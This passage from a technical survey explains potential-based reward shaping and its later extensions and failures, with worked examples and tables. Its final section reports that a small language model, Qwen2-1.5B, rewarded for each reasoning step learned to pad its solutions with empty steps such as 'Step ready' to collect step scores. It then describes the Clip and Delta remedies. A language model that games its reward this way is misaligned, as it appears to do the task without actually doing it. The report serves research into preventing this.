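where n is the number of flags collected and t an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The formula divides the journey into five equal legs. An agent that has finished n of them is, on average, halfway through the next, which explains the 0.5. The potential rises from −0.9t with no flags to −0.1t with all four, so each flag earns 0.2t. The agent gets no guidance between flags. Ng, Harada and Russell also tried a more finely tuned potential, Φ₁, on the same grid.

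Without a discount, this potential amounts to a plain bonus for each flag. The bonus is safe because each flag, unlike a touch of the soccer ball, can count only once, and the agent must collect all of them to finish.

The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that distance and subgoal potentials can bring "substantial reductions in learning time". The test conditions suited shaping, though, because the designers knew where the goal was and how often moves succeeded, and on an open grid a potential based on Manhattan distance is close to the true value function. If a long wall stood between the agent and the goal, the same potential would reward the agent for approaching the wall and then penalise it for the steps needed to get round.

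### Shaping as a choice of starting estimates

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a designer can get the same effect without adding any reward. He compared two Q-learning agents:

- L starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward F.
- L′ starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward.

If both agents make the same moves, every update changes their estimates by the same amount. An example is the corridor with potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, using γ = 0.99, a step size of 0.5 and Q₀ = 0. The agents step right from the third cell to the fourth, then into the goal, and later repeat the step from the third cell.

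| Move | Error for L | L's estimate | Error for L′ | L′'s estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third cell to fourth | −1 + (8.91 − 6) + 0 − 0 = 1.91 | 0 → 0.955 | −1 + 8.91 − 6 = 1.91 | 6 → 6.955 |
| Fourth cell to goal | 100 + (0 − 9) + 0 − 0 = 91 | 0 → 45.5 | 100 + 0 − 9 = 91 | 9 → 54.5 |
| Third cell to fourth again | −1 + 2.91 + 45.045 − 0.955 = 46 | 0.955 → 23.955 | −1 + 53.955 − 6.955 = 46 | 6.955 → 29.955 |

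The errors agree on every line, and the estimates for a cell always differ by its potential.

The general proof is by induction. Suppose that the two agents have changed their estimates equally so far, and write Δ for the change to each entry. On the next move, the error for L is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [ Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′) ] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

and the error for L′ is

r + γ max [ Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′) ] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

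Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it can be moved outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions identical. The changes both start at zero, so they stay equal. Wiewiora proved this for Q-learning and stated that it extends to Sarsa, related methods and versions with eligibility traces.

The agents also have to choose the same moves. Apart from chance, they do if the probability of each action depends only on the differences between the estimates in a state, because L′ has the same number, Φ(s), added to all of them. Most of the usual rules for choosing actions meet this condition. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and an ε-greedy agent does the same except that it takes a random action with probability ε. The softmax rule chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power Q/τ, where τ sets how random the choice is. Adding Φ(s)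 to every estimate multiplies all these terms by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

A rule that made the probabilities proportional to the estimates themselves would not qualify. Two actions with estimates of 1 and 3 would have probabilities of 25% and 75%, but adding 6 to both estimates would change these to about 44% and 56%.

For an agent with a table, receiving the shaping reward at every step is therefore equivalent to adjusting its starting estimates once, before the first move. This also explains why the guidance fades. With a step size of 0.5, an estimate retains less than 0.1% of its own starting value after ten updates, though the starting values of neighbouring states can still influence it for a while.

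The result settles part of the disagreement between Matarić and Sutton and Barto over whether a designer's knowledge belongs in the reward or in the starting estimates. When the knowledge takes the form of a potential and the agent stores its estimates in a table, the two methods are equivalent, and Wiewiora recommends changing the starting estimates because it is simpler. When there are too many states for a table, the agent typically uses an adjustable function instead, which is harder to give chosen starting values. He suggests that shaping may still be useful there, particularly if the potential can use details of the state that the agent's representation leaves out.

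The equivalence also changes how the 1999 experiments should be interpreted. In a task where every step gives a reward of −1, starting all estimates at zero is optimistic, and Koenig and Simmons had shown that this alone makes an agent search systematically. The unshaped agent was therefore already exploring well rather than wandering at random. On a five-by-five grid, Φ₀ in effect lowers the initial estimates in the starting corner from 0 to −10, close to their true value, and half of Φ₀ lowers them to −5. Shaping saved the agent from having to learn, cell by cell, that the goal was far away.

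A potential that is too low makes the starting estimates pessimistic, and Wiewiora warns that the search for the goal may then take exponential time.

### Scale and starting values

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that even the ideal potential can fail if the agent's starting estimates don't suit it. They used V\* as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid where the agent earned a task reward only for entering the goal, and they set every starting estimate to the same number, q.

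When the agent first tries an action, its estimate moves towards R′ + γq, where R′ is the shaped reward. The estimate therefore rises only if

R′ > (1 − γ)q

With V\* as the potential, the best move earns a reward of 0 and a worse one earns less. The table compares their results with the effect of an agent's first attempts, calculated for γ = 0.95, the discount factor they used in later grid tests.

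| Starting estimate | First try of a best move | First try of a move away from the goal | Result within 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Estimate falls | Estimate falls | Did not converge |
| 0 | No change | Estimate falls | Converged fast but took long to stabilise |
| −0.01 | Estimate rises | Estimate falls | Converged fast and stayed stable |
| −1 | Estimate rises | Estimate rises if the goal is more than 14 moves away | Did not converge |

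(The third value is printed as 0.01, but it is described as pessimistic about the best actions, which fits −0.01.) If an agent's estimates start at 1, every action, including the best, turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all repeatedly. If they start at −1, almost any action turns out better than estimated, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it happened to try first. If they start at 0, the agent cannot distinguish a best action it has already found from one it has never tried.

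A larger potential doesn't solve this. The goal has a potential of zero, so an agent that enters it from state s loses all of Φ(s). Suppose the goal earns 1, other moves earn nothing and q is 0. If the cell beside the goal has a potential of 9, the agent earns 1 − 9 = −8 the first time it enters the goal from there, and its estimate for that move falls. The theorem still holds and the agent will eventually learn to enter the goal, but the shaping reward at first discourages it from doing so. Müller and Kudenko show that the potentials in such a task must stay between 0 and 1 to avoid this.

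They propose shifting the potential instead, by adding a constant to every state except those where an episode ends:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1)

This adds b = (1 − γ)q − r to the reward for every move that doesn't end the episode, where r is the usual task reward per step. By Wiewiora's result, the shifted agent behaves as if its estimates had started at Φ(s) + r/(1 − γ), whatever the value of q. The second term is the return from earning r on every step forever. In a task with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.95, it is −20, the value of never reaching the goal.

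Discounting causes a separate problem. If the potential rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, each correct step on a 25-by-25 grid raises it by 1/48. With γ = 0.95, this increase no longer offsets the discount once the potential exceeds about 0.4, so a correct step earns a negative shaping reward for roughly the last 60% of the way. It still earns more than a wrong step, but an agent whose estimates start at zero will prefer an action it hasn't tried. The undiscounted grids of 1999 did not have this problem. Müller and Kudenko avoid it with a potential that grows exponentially. With their base of 32, each correct step multiplies the potential by about 1.075, which more than offsets the discount.

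They tested the shift on a grid with starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. When reaching the goal gave the only reward, the agent learned the best policy within 250,000 steps only if b had the value given by their formula. When every step gave a reward of −1, again only the formula's value of b led to the best policy, but some of the five runs converged quickly and others never did. The shift had lowered most potentials by about 20, so ending an episode gave a large reward, even when the episode ended because it reached the 250-step limit. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

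Müller and Kudenko then replaced the table with a neural network in two standard problems. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 per step. The potential was higher the closer the pole was to vertical. Agents reliably learned faster and better than without shaping when b was zero or negative, but hardly learned at all when b was positive. A possible reason is that, by the formula for the shift, every potential drops by 100 when γ = 0.99 and b = 1, so an agent that lets the pole fall immediately earns about 100.

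In Mountain Car, the underpowered-car task described earlier, every step carries a penalty of 1. The potential was the car's speed, which is a flawed guide because the car has to slow down whenever it turns round. Only agents with b at 0 or 1 reliably solved the task, and b = 1, which cancels the penalty per step, gave the best policies. Each result is an average of ten training runs. The results support the direction of the shift more than its exact size, because an untrained network's starting estimates vary from state to state.

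### Advice about actions

A potential that rates only states can't directly encode advice about actions, such as "turn right here". The agent has to turn right, reach a better state and learn from the reward. In 2003, Wiewiora and two co-authors extended the method to potentials Φ(s, a) that rate actions as well as states. They proposed two versions and gave theoretical and experimental reasons for choosing between them based on the kind of potential.

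Look-ahead advice uses the action the agent will take next:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

As before, the shaping terms cancel to leave a total of −Φ(s, a) for the first state and action. But this total now depends on the agent's first choice, so the learned values no longer rank the actions correctly. In the third cell of the corridor, stepping right is worth 98 and stepping left about 94.06. If the designer advises stepping right by giving it a potential of 10 and stepping left a potential of 0, the shaped values are 88 and 94.06, and a greedy agent would go left. To correct this, the agent adds Φ(s, a) back to its estimates whenever it chooses an action. The correction also makes the agent follow the advice before it has learned anything, because it then compares 10 with 0 and goes right.

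Look-back advice uses the previous state and action, here marked with a minus sign:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(s⁻, a⁻)/γ

An agent that steps to the right receives 10 immediately. On the next step it loses 10/0.99, or about 10.1, which discounting reduces to exactly 10. The shaping rewards over the rest of the run total −Φ(s⁻, a⁻)/γ. This total depends only on a choice the agent has already made, so it is the same for every action now available, and the agent can use its estimates without correcting them.

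The drawback is extra noise. Two agents that reach the same state by different actions have different amounts deducted from their rewards, and a table with one entry per state and action averages over these amounts. The average is the same for every action only if the agent's choice doesn't depend on how it reached the state.

### How far ahead the agent has to look

Wiewiora's result describes how shaping affects the estimates, but not how much time it saves. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, observed that researchers had shown faster learning in experiments but had largely not analysed which shaping rewards produce it. They proposed a measure called the reward horizon, which is the number of decisions an agent has to look ahead to identify the right choice from the rewards.

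A task has a reward horizon of H if it meets two conditions. First, an agent that finds the best plan for only the next H steps must, with high probability, also have found the best first action for the whole task. Second, the returns of competing plans must not vary so much that chance hides the difference between them. The first condition has to hold only in the states that an optimal policy can reach from the start. Laud and DeJong call these states the ideal critical region.

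Their algorithm tries every H-step plan from a state often enough to identify the best one, fixes that plan's first action, and moves on to states farther along. They proved that the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with H and slightly faster than linearly with the size of the critical region. It doesn't depend on the number of states outside that region.

In the five-by-five grid with a reward only at the goal, an agent in the starting corner must look eight moves ahead to see any reward, which means comparing 65,536 sequences of moves. With V\* as the potential, it needs to look only one move ahead and compare four moves. If moves always succeed, an optimal route passes through eight states before the goal, and trying all four moves in each of them takes 32 attempts to find the whole route.

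With a potential-based reward, the agent's shaped return over a horizon of H steps is its task reward plus γᴴΦ(s_H), minus a constant that depends only on where it started. A chess program works the same way when it searches a few moves ahead and scores the resulting position. The more accurate the score, the less the program has to search. The horizon can also be measured for extra rewards that are not potential-based, but a short horizon then guarantees only that the agent quickly learns the shaped task.

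Laud and DeJong tested the idea on a simulated two-legged walker that had to travel as far as possible in about 30 actions. They took their best shaping function from *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* and delayed its reward. They trained the walker with ordinary ε-greedy Q-learning and averaged each result over ten experiments.

| Shaping reward given | Episodes until the average distance reached 11 metres |
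|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

Immediate shaping made learning five times as fast, and each added delay reduced the gain. Some of the slowdown may come from a weaker signal, because at the end of each interval the agent received the average of the shaping rewards in it, not their sum. With an interval of 15, it received about a fifteenth as much shaping reward in total. Learning time also grew much more slowly than exponentially, roughly tripling when the delay increased fifteenfold. This doesn't contradict the proof, which gives an upper limit for a different algorithm.

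### Easing the physics

In 2000, Randløv made the physics of the problem easier instead of changing the reward, so the agent had no extra reward to collect in a loop. In an MDP, this means changing the transition probabilities during training. The designer then restores the normal physics, and the agent continues to learn in the real task.

Suppose a designer trains an agent to ride a bicycle under a tenth of normal gravity. A leaning bicycle then takes about three times as long to fall, because the time varies inversely with the square root of gravity, so a beginner has about three times as many decisions in which to recover. When gravity returns to normal, the agent keeps its estimates from the easy version. In light of Wiewiora's result, this is another way to choose starting estimates, but here the agent has learned them by practice, and they distinguish between actions as well as states.

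Such estimates can mislead the agent. A bicycle riding a circle with a radius of 30 metres at 2.8 metres per second has to lean by about 1.5 degrees under normal gravity and by about 15 degrees under a tenth of it. An agent that has learned to treat 15 degrees as a safe lean has to unlearn this when normal gravity returns. Lowering gravity in small stages would make each adjustment smaller, but the designer would have to plan more stages.

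Later work applied the same idea to hardware, using a one-legged hopping robot. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *shaping the reward landscape without shaping the reward* describes changing the robot's effective weight and measuring how this altered the rewards it could obtain. The researchers call such aids training wheels and treat the robot's starting conditions as another part of the MDP that a designer can make easier. A real robot needs a mechanical support that someone has to build and later remove, whereas a designer can change gravity in a simulator by editing one number.

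## Conditions, failed extensions and repairs since 2003

Most reinforcement-learning programs end an episode as soon as the agent reaches an end state, which can break the guarantee of the 1999 theorem. Shaping rewards cancel because each state's potential is subtracted when the agent leaves that state. The agent never leaves the last state, so that state's potential remains in the total reward. Researchers have since found that the guarantee can also fail when potentials change during learning, when they rate actions, or when extra rewards depend on the agent's history. Some of the repairs restore the guarantee but make the agent learn more slowly than it would without shaping.

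### Episodes with more than one end

Suppose an undiscounted task starts in a state with potential 0 and can end in either of two states. State A gives a reward of 10 and has potential 0, while state B gives a reward of 8 and has potential 5. The agent should go to A, but shaping raises the return for reaching B to 8 + 5 = 13 and leaves the return for A at 10, so the agent learns to go to B.

In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) traced the error to the term that remains after the cancellation. Over an episode of N steps, the shaping rewards add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence s₀, but its actions help determine s_N, the state where the episode ends. Discounting rarely removes the problem. In his example, one final state gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent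 prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

The discounted version of the 1999 proof avoids this because its agent never stops. After entering B, the agent loses a little on every further step, and in the long run these losses cancel the whole gain. If a program ends the episode at B, the agent keeps the gain without incurring the losses.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in any state where an episode ends, which makes B worth 8 again. In his 2010 doctoral thesis he had proposed giving no shaping reward for the last move, but that only moves the problem back one step. If a room with potential 0 comes before A and a room with potential 5 comes before B, the agent earns 5 on entering the room before B and 8 on moving from there to B, for a total of 13 again. If B's potential is set to zero and the last move is shaped too, that move earns 8 − 5 = 3 and the total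 is 8.

The rule also covers episodes that end because time runs out. A state's potential is set to zero in an episode that ends there, but it can keep its usual value in all others. The sums then cancel, but an agent that doesn't know how much time is left may attribute the final adjustment to the state it was in.

Without discounting, the terminal states can also share any other potential, as Grześ shows, so a goal potential of 9 did no harm in Klassen's corridor. With discounting, even a single terminal state's potential can change which policy is best. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 and has a potential of −2, with γ = 0.99. After the potentials along the way cancel, arriving yields 1 − 1.98 = −0.98, so the agent does better never to arrive.

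The same leftover term matters in games with several agents, where the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Two groups proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged. Grześ found an exception in a two-player game that one of the groups had used as a test. The first player's opening move leads either to a guaranteed reward of 9 or to a room where both players choose again. There they earn 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. No equilibrium ends in a mismatch, because the first player could have taken the 9 instead.

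If the mismatch has a potential of 30, every other state has 0, and the game stops after two moves, then a mismatch is worth −10 + 30 = 20, ignoring the discount. Neither player can gain by avoiding it, so shaping has created a new equilibrium at the worst outcome in the game. Setting the final potential to zero removes this equilibrium.

The leftover term is useful in one algorithm, R-max, which learns a model of its environment and plans as though every state it hasn't tried often enough offered the highest possible return. Its plans stop at these unknown states, so the planner treats them as terminal. If their potentials were all zero, shaping could not affect where the agent explores. Grześ proved that the algorithm remains optimistic as long as no unknown state has a negative potential, so a designer can give the more promising unknown states higher potentials to draw the agent to them.

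### Potentials that change during learning

A designer may want to improve the potential while the agent is learning. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if the shaping reward has the form

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

Here Φₜ is the potential in use when the agent arrived in s, and Φₜ₊₁ is the one in use when it arrives in s′. The value added when the agent arrives in a state is therefore the value subtracted when it leaves, even if the designer has changed the potential in between. Over n steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γⁿΦₙ(sₙ) − Φ₀(s₀), as with a fixed potential.

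It's easy to look up a changing potential at the wrong time. Suppose a state's potential falls by 1 whenever the agent visits it, to encourage exploration. When the agent arrives in a state with a potential of 5, the program adds 5 to the reward, and the potential then falls to 4. If the program looks up the potential again when the agent leaves, it subtracts only 4, and the agent keeps 1. By going back and forth between two such states, the agent gains 1 per visit for as long as the potentials keep falling. With Devlin and Kudenko's form, the program subtracts the original 5, so the agent gains nothing.

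Many current learners also store past moves and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating a stored move's shaping reward. If the program recalculates only the potential on arrival, the reward's two terms come from different versions of the potential and the proof fails. If it recalculates both terms with the current potential, the reward has the safe form from 1999, but the agent faces a series of slightly different tasks instead of one.

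*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on both the zero potential at the end and Devlin and Kudenko's result, which it takes to allow improving a potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma is more cautious, arguing that the guarantee applies to a task whose state includes everything the potential depends on. If the potential follows a schedule fixed in advance, adding a clock to the state is enough. If it is computed from the agent's own estimates, the state would have to include those estimates, and a result about that enlarged task implies little about optimal policies in the original one.

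Both positions have merit. The shaping rewards cancel along every run, whatever caused the potential to change, so no complete run gains an unfair advantage. But the learner no longer has fixed values to converge to. The shaped value of an action is its original value minus the state's current potential, so the agent's estimates have to change as the potential does. This offset is at least the same for every action in a state, unless the potential also depends on the action.

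### Turning any reward into a potential

Experts often know which actions are good but can't say how promising each state is. Assigning potentials to actions only partly solves this problem. Suppose an expert wants to encourage an action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other and the agent repeats it, the undiscounted shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so the action gets no encouragement. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues had this example in mind when they proposed, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), that the expert specify the extra reward directly and the program find a matching potential.

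Call the expert's reward R†. Alongside its usual estimates, the agent learns a second table Φ(s, a), using −R† as the reward. Once this table has settled, its entries satisfy, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

which rearranges to

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a)

The left-hand side is a difference of potentials, and the right-hand side is what the expert asked for. Wiewiora had shown earlier that an agent with potentials on actions must add them back before comparing its estimates. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that here the agent only has to add back the table's starting values, so no correction is necessary if the table starts at zero.

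They tested the method on a simplified version of the bicycle problem, a 20-by-20 grid in which R† rewarded every move to the right or down, towards the goal. When an agent received R† directly, its performance got worse with training as it discovered a positive reward cycle. An agent with the converted reward learned much faster than one without shaping.

In a second test, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart for up to 10,000 steps, and R† rewarded it for pushing the cart towards the side where the pole was leaning. The table shows the average number of steps in the last tenth of training, over 50 runs.

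| Extra reward | Best discount factor | Steps with that factor | Steps with a factor of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| R† added directly | 0.99 | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| R† used as a potential | 0.99 | 8,618 | 80 |
| Potential from the pole's angle | 0.99 | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| R† converted with a second table | 0.4 | 9,982 | 8,662 |

Adding R† directly does little harm here, because an endless loop is close to what the task requires. The discount factor of 0.4 in the last row is odd, though, because it reduces a reward five steps away to 1% of its weight. The agent can hardly have been looking ahead to the penalty for dropping the pole, and was probably following the advice directly.

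### The flaw in the conversion and its replacement

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that the guarantee was false. (Harutyunyan was one of the authors.) From any time t onwards, the shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), the current entry in the second table. The starting value, which the 2015 proof used, is correct only for the agent's very first move. An agent that follows its uncorrected estimates therefore compares

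Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

The second table learned from −R†, so once it has settled, −Φ(s, a) is the expected return from R†. The agent then estimates the return from the task plus the return from R†, just as it would have if the designer had simply added R†. Because the conversion reproduces the effect of the expert's reward, it also brings back the loops.

The 2015 tests did not reveal this because the advice was good, and perhaps also because the loops take time to yield a positive reward. On the 20-by-20 grid, an agent could earn R† indefinitely by pushing right against the right-hand wall, assuming the move leaves it in place. With the published settings and an R† of 1, the converted reward for a push starts at about −0.1 and turns positive only after about 94 consecutive pushes, by which time an agent would normally have moved on.

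Behboudian and colleagues tested the 2015 method with bad advice instead. On a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.3, their expert gave a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. An agent beside the goal gets 1 for entering it, but a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, for stepping away and coming back forever. The method failed to reach the optimal policy in their experiments, and more exploration didn't help. The agent learned the optimal policy when it added the current Φₜ(s, a) back to its estimates.

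With *good* advice, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent without any advice. The entries in the second table keep falling while the agent receives positive advice. If the program calculated a shaping reward when an entry was −1, and the entry has since fallen to −1.5, adding back −1.5 subtracts 0.5 too much for the action the expert recommended.

Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns one table from the task reward and another from the advice, and picks the action with the highest value of

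Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 over a chosen number of episodes. After that, the agent is an ordinary learner, so bad advice can slow its learning but not change the policy it finally learns. PIES learned faster than an unaided agent on the 20-by-20 grid and in a version of the pole task, and it recovered from the bad expert on the small grid. However, these results depended partly on the choice of fading time. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues used 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good, and a designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't make that choice in advance.

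### Curiosity bonuses and their repayment

Another common type of extra reward encourages exploration, for instance by giving the agent a bonus when it reaches a rarely visited state or sees something it failed to predict. These curiosity bonuses depend on the agent's history and not just on its last move, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover them, and they can distract the agent from its task. In an experiment by Burda and colleagues, an agent rewarded for seeing things it couldn't predict kept watching a screen of flashing random images.

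Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, made the agent repay its bonuses. It receives them as usual until the last of the episode's N steps, where in place of a bonus it receives

−( F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ )

The divisions by γ make up for the discount. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step leads to a deduction of about 2.7 if the deduction comes 100 steps later. At any point in the episode, the discounted sum of the remaining bonuses and the deduction equals minus the total of the bonuses already received, adjusted for the discount. The agent's next action can't change that sum, so the bonuses can't change which action is best. The proof assumes that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later, which excludes some measures of how much control the agent has over its future.

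The bonuses guide the agent only until it learns that they are later subtracted. Forbes and colleagues therefore regard the long delay before the subtraction as an advantage, whereas designers of shaping rewards usually try to shorten the delay between an action and its consequences.

The repayment also makes the end of an episode look very bad, even if the agent has just reached the goal. They therefore devised a second version that first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that gains and repayments average zero. They tested both on an eight-by-eight grid where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for entering a state was α divided by the number of visits to that state in that episode. Each cell of the table gives the training steps needed to converge, in millions, followed by the average episode length afterwards.

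| Bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95; 35.9 | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Never repaid | 1.46; 37.3 | 2.88; 60.5 | 6.07; 62.0 |
| Repaid | 2.29; 37.1 | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Repaid, average subtracted | 1.67; 36.4 | 1.67; 51.8 | 1.26; 51.2 |

In the right-hand column, where the plain bonus distorted the task most, the agent learned almost five times as fast with the averaged version as with the plain bonus, and it found shorter routes. In the left-hand column, it learned faster with the plain bonus. Forbes and colleagues suggest that on an easier task the agent may learn to ignore the bonuses before it has finished learning the task. With the third row's bonuses, which carry the same guarantee as the fourth row's, the agent hardly ever reached the goal in two of the three settings.

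Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that deducting the bonuses at the end of an episode fails in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must explore for a long time before scoring. Episodes can be very long, and the deduction grows exponentially with their length. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 leads to a deduction of about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. The agent never scored. An intermediate scheme that deducted each bonus after a fixed delay worked best with a delay of one step, but still did worse than the plain bonus. With PIES, adapted to fade out the bonus by the middle of training, the agent did well at first, but its performance declined sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

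The ADOPS method keeps separate estimates of the returns from the task and from the bonuses. If an action is worse for the task than the agent's current policy but its bonuses would make it look at least as good, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action looks slightly worse. If an action is at least as good for the task but the bonuses would make it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus. It leaves all other bonuses unchanged and does not cancel them with later penalties.

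The resulting bonus is not a difference of potentials, and it can be safe only because ADOPS uses what the agent has learned about its current task. The guarantee therefore depends on the agent's estimates eventually being accurate, and on the agent not settling on a policy that a change to one action would clearly improve. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, every version of ADOPS scored higher on average than the plain bonus. Forbes and colleagues report a statistically significant difference for one variant, with 20 runs of each (p = 0.038).

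### Changes that are safe in one task only

Skalse and colleagues catalogued the reward changes that are safe in a given task. Their definition of potential shaping requires the potential to be zero at end states. Their list also includes S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

On the slippery floor, for example, a step succeeds eight times in ten and otherwise leaves the agent in place. Suppose the designer adds 1 for each success and subtracts 4 for each slip. The average change is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the extra rewards don't change any policy's expected return, although they are not a difference of potentials. But if the floor is drier than the designer thought and steps succeed nine times in ten, each attempt adds an average of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. With γ = 0.99, wandering for ever is then worth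 50, compared with at most 1 for reaching the goal.

Skalse and colleagues were mainly interested in programs that infer a reward from data, such as an expert's behaviour. The data usually fit many rewards. If these rewards all have the same optimal policies, a program that only needs an optimal policy can use any of them, so it matters which differences between rewards are harmless.

### What policy invariance leaves open

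Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so it can't correct a mistake in the task reward. The designer of the maze robot gave it a reward of 1 for escaping, without a discount, so it had no reason to hurry. A potential that rises towards the exit might help the robot find its way out, but a slow escape would still be worth as much as a fast one. Similarly, if the task reward had included the soccer player's reward for touching the ball, vibrating against the ball would have remained optimal under any potential.

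Invariance does not guarantee faster learning either. Bahrpeyma notes that the theory offers far more guidance on which extra rewards are safe than on which ones help. The corrected conversion of 2020 and the unaveraged repayment of 2024 both had proofs of safety, yet an agent using either could do worse than with the rewards it replaced.

An agent that stops short of the optimum but comes close to the best shaped return also comes close to the best task return. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will come close, and it doesn't cover how the agent will behave in the meantime. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, and later Jonathan Sorg, argued that designers should judge a reward by what a limited agent achieves with it, even if the reward differs from the designer's own objective. Bahrpeyma lists Sorg's work among methods that adjust rewards according to measured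 performance on the task.

The results from *Montezuma's Revenge* support them. The plain bonus can change the optimal policy, but agents scored more with it than with bonuses that were delayed or later subtracted, which preserve the optimal policy. The agents were nowhere near optimal and none was going to find that policy, so a designer had little reason to preserve it by insisting on the potential-based form.

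The reply is that a reward chosen this way suits one learner in one task, and the designer has to test it again when either changes, including when the learner improves. On the 20-by-20 grid, the agent that received the expert's reward directly did worse the longer it trained, because it took time to find the loop. A good potential can also help a limited agent by reducing how far it has to look ahead, and it stays safe if the agent later improves. Where nobody can supply a good potential, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the case for a reward outside the potential form is much stronger.

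## Rewards for reasoning steps in language models

Language models that learn to solve mathematics problems also face a sparse reward. The model writes out a solution, a program checks its final answer against the known one, and the model receives a reward only if they match. A solution can run to dozens of steps, and a single reward at the end does not show which steps helped. Some researchers therefore added a score for every step. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues found that one model trained this way learned to write pointless steps to collect their scores.

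### Scoring each step

When a language model solves a problem step by step, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next step of the solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the transitions are trivial, because each action only adds text. The model therefore can never return to an earlier state, so a positive reward cycle cannot occur. But the model can repeat a sentence and be rewarded for it again, which raises the total reward just as a cycle would.

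The scores come from a process reward model, a second model that reads the question and the steps so far and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. It learns from labelled steps. People can label them by hand, but Gao and colleagues did it automatically. They had a language model finish the solution eight times from each step and labelled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer.

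Under this rule, a remark that adds nothing to a sound solution will usually count as correct, because it doesn't stop the model from finishing the solution. A scorer can therefore learn its labels perfectly and still give padding a high score.

### Summed scores in practice

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. They gave a correct answer a weight of 5 and each step score a weight of 1, and summed them. Six steps with scores of 0.9 each therefore add up to 5.4, which is more than a correct answer earns.

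The model's solutions grew longer and their steps shorter, until some steps were a single word or an emoji. In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a number sequence. Its opening steps, such as "Understand pattern", named things to do without doing them, and scored above 0.9. Much later, it wrote steps such as "Step ready", which scored only 0.12. Even these added to the return, because each score was a probability and so never negative. The whole solution had a return of 146.42.

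Gao and colleagues also padded correct solutions by hand, repeating a middle step or adding nonsense at the end. Both kinds of padding raised the summed score far above that of the original solution. Two common remedies are to divide the scores by the number of steps and to subtract a penalty for each step, but some padded versions still scored higher than the originals.

### Clipping and differences

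Their first remedy, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score q and cuts off anything above zero:

r = min(q − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.4 gets −0.5. No step can get a positive reward, so padding can't raise the total. However, the total penalty has no limit. If the scorer wrongly gives twelve sound steps 0.4 each, their penalties add up to 6, which is more than the reward for the correct answer.

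Their other remedy, Delta, uses differences. If a solution has K steps and q_k is the score after step k, the rewards are:

- q_k − q_{k+1} for each step up to K − 2
- q_{K−1} for the last step but one
- 0 for the last step, where the answer itself earns the reward

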